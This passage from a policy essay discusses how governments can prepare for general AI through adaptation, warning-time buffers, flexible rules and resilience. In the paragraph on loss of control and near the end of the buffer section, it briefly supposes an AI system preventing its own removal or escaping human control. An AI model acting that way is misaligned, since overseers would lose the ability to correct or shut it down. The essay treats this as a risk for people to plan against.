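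Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that planners should reconsider any assumption of a late date. One is an AI system that completes multi-week software projects on its own. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By late 2026, the best models could handle tasks of about one work week in METR's tests, and Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision. Neither figure measures exactly what Sarma and colleagues describe, but both are close enough to justify planning for an early date now.

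They advise against letting such signs trigger a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of them. The importance of a new ability also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. But if officials are only asked to reconsider policy, they can ignore the request. A compromise would be to require a named agency to publish a response within, say, 60 days, without prescribing its content.

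### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Institutions can also depend less on a forecast by preparing for particular harms. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of public access. The paper compares this to adapting to climate change, which reduces the damage from warming without reducing emissions.

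The path to harm from AI can be divided into five steps: someone develops an AI system, other people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Safety training and restrictions on access affect the first two steps, while adaptation affects the other three.

For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer and steal its designs. The company could *avoid* some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It could *defend* against the rest by training staff to recognize fraudulent emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. It could *remedy* a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that a buyer couldn't rely on the stolen designs.

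A government that applied this framework to AI-assisted attacks on power grids and hospitals would need all three kinds of measure:

| Kind of measure | Purpose | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make attacks harder or riskier to attempt | Agree with other countries on how to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defense | Stop attempted attacks from succeeding | Help utilities share warnings and use AI to find and repair weaknesses |
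| Remedy | Limit the damage from successful attacks | Require backup power for hospitals and rehearse restarting the grid |

Several imperfect measures can together give good protection. If avoidance prevented half of the attacks, defense stopped 80% of the rest, and remedies halved the damage from those that succeeded, total damage would fall by 95%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one measure is more likely to get past the next.

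Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons not to rely only on controlling the AI itself. Users can remove or bypass some safeguards. Restrictions block helpful uses as well as harmful ones, so a model blocked from discussing virology is less useful to scientists fighting disease. Finally, training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to control more and more developers. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

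In one account, adaptation is a repeated cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. *Resilience* is the capacity to keep doing this. Governments can build it by funding researchers who assess AI risks, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Recognizing a danger isn't enough, since countries took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

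The framework fits loss of control less well. Bernardi and colleagues suggest testing AI thoroughly before it makes high-stakes decisions, requiring human approval, and giving agencies the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers. These measures work only if people can recognize a bad decision and the system can't prevent its own removal. They also suggest investing heavily in making AI act as people wish, but that changes the AI, so it hardly counts as adaptation under their definition.

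### Adaptation buffers

Governments may have some warning time before a dangerous AI ability becomes widespread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when the most advanced models have the ability, or clearly soon will, and ends when the ability is widely available.

The buffer ends because the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. Genewein and colleagues' estimates for hardware and algorithms imply that it falls 4.5-fold a year. A system that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $11 million after three years and about $540,000 after five. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, and would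 still miss some.

Toner concludes that governments can't keep dangerous abilities from spreading forever and should use the time before they spread to prepare. In computer security, governments could train the operators of essential services, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the newest models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. To prepare for AI-assisted biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers these as examples, not firm recommendations.

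Estimates of the buffer's length differ. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best models. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that open models lag by four months. These estimates can all be right, because people can use a model on rented computers long before it runs on a laptop. A well-funded criminal group could rent the computers, so a government planning against one should use the shorter estimates.

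A few months is too short for most of the work. If securing a country's water companies takes three years and the buffer lasts four months, the work has to begin 32 months before the dangerous ability first appears. Governments would have to act on a forecast, but computer attacks are easier to forecast than general AI, and those forecasts are easier to check.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: better tests and forecasts could give earlier warning of an ability, and developers could delay its wide release. A six-month delay would hardly change the chance of general AI by 2051, but it would lengthen a four-month buffer to ten months. Such delays are therefore much more useful for this kind of preparation than their effect on long-range forecasts suggests, provided defenders use the extra time.

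She doubts the strategy would be enough if several dangers arrived within a few years. The strategy also doesn't address systems that escape human control, since the first such system could do harm before anyone else had a copy.

### The risk of writing rules for the wrong technology

Early preparation can fail because nobody yet knows what the technology will be like. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the best-known version of this problem in 1980, and Genus and Stirling discuss it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they understand the harms, change has become slow and expensive.

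*The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticizes current rules, including the European Union's AI Act, as either obscure or based on fixed categories that assume lawmakers can define risks in advance. The Act's history supports the second criticism. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add them before the Act became law in 2024.

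*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma made control impossible. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several options open, choosing systems that tolerate mistakes and making decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, a legislature could give each rule a review date, or it could require developers to show that a model is safe but let them choose how to build it. However, companies find it harder to plan around rules that may change.

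Experience since 1980 also suggests that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that industrial countries have managed several kinds of technological risk well. One is new technology that causes familiar harms, such as a new engine that emits pollutants regulators already understand. Another covers systems such as passenger aircraft and nuclear power plants, where a small number of skilled operators can build in several layers of protection.

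The article finds that diffuse and loosely defined technologies are harder to control, and AI seems to be one of them. But parts of the problem are easier to control. A biological attack needs materials and equipment whether or not AI helped to plan it, so screening DNA orders is useful even if future AI looks nothing like a language model. Governments can also inspect the most advanced AI systems, much as they inspect nuclear plants, while only a few companies have them, but inspection becomes much harder once the systems spread.

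### What preparation takes from present needs

Money that a government spends preparing for a distant event can't also pay for nurses or housing. The estimate from LEAP's forecasts is about a 59% chance that general AI won't arrive by the end of 2051. If it hasn't arrived by then, measures with no other purpose will have wasted money that people needed in the meantime.

Many measures that prepare for general AI have other uses. Backup power helps a hospital during a storm, and a system that detects engineered viruses can also detect a new strain of flu. A government that is unsure of the date can start with these measures and pay for them partly from its existing emergency budget.

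The objection is stronger against stockpiles and reserve funds. Protective masks often have a shelf life of around five years, so a government that bought some in 2027 would have to replace them three times to keep a usable stock until 2045. Designing a benefits system early is cheap compared with setting aside enough money to pay benefits to half the workforce, which could take decades of higher taxes. It makes sense to do the cheap planning first and leave the largest spending until the evidence for an early date is stronger.

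### Resilience instead of a deadline

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They oppose relying on restrictions on AI companies, partly because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could make those restrictions ineffective and leave an unprepared society exposed.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and attackers could download the tools freely. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at repairing them. The early years were rough, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect a difficult period with AI too, especially for schools, hospitals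 and small government agencies.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have failed to invest in resilience, despite its usefulness, because so many people have to cooperate to build it. A president can restrict a few companies by order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities takes legislation, money and years of work by many agencies. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their case. A government that builds resilience this slowly can't count on having it in time, so it may need temporary restrictions while the work goes on.

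Resilience also can't replace planning for irreversible harms, such as a permanent loss of control of AI. Safeguards against that loss have to work before the first system that could cause it exists, so governments should plan to have them ready by the earliest plausible date, not the median.
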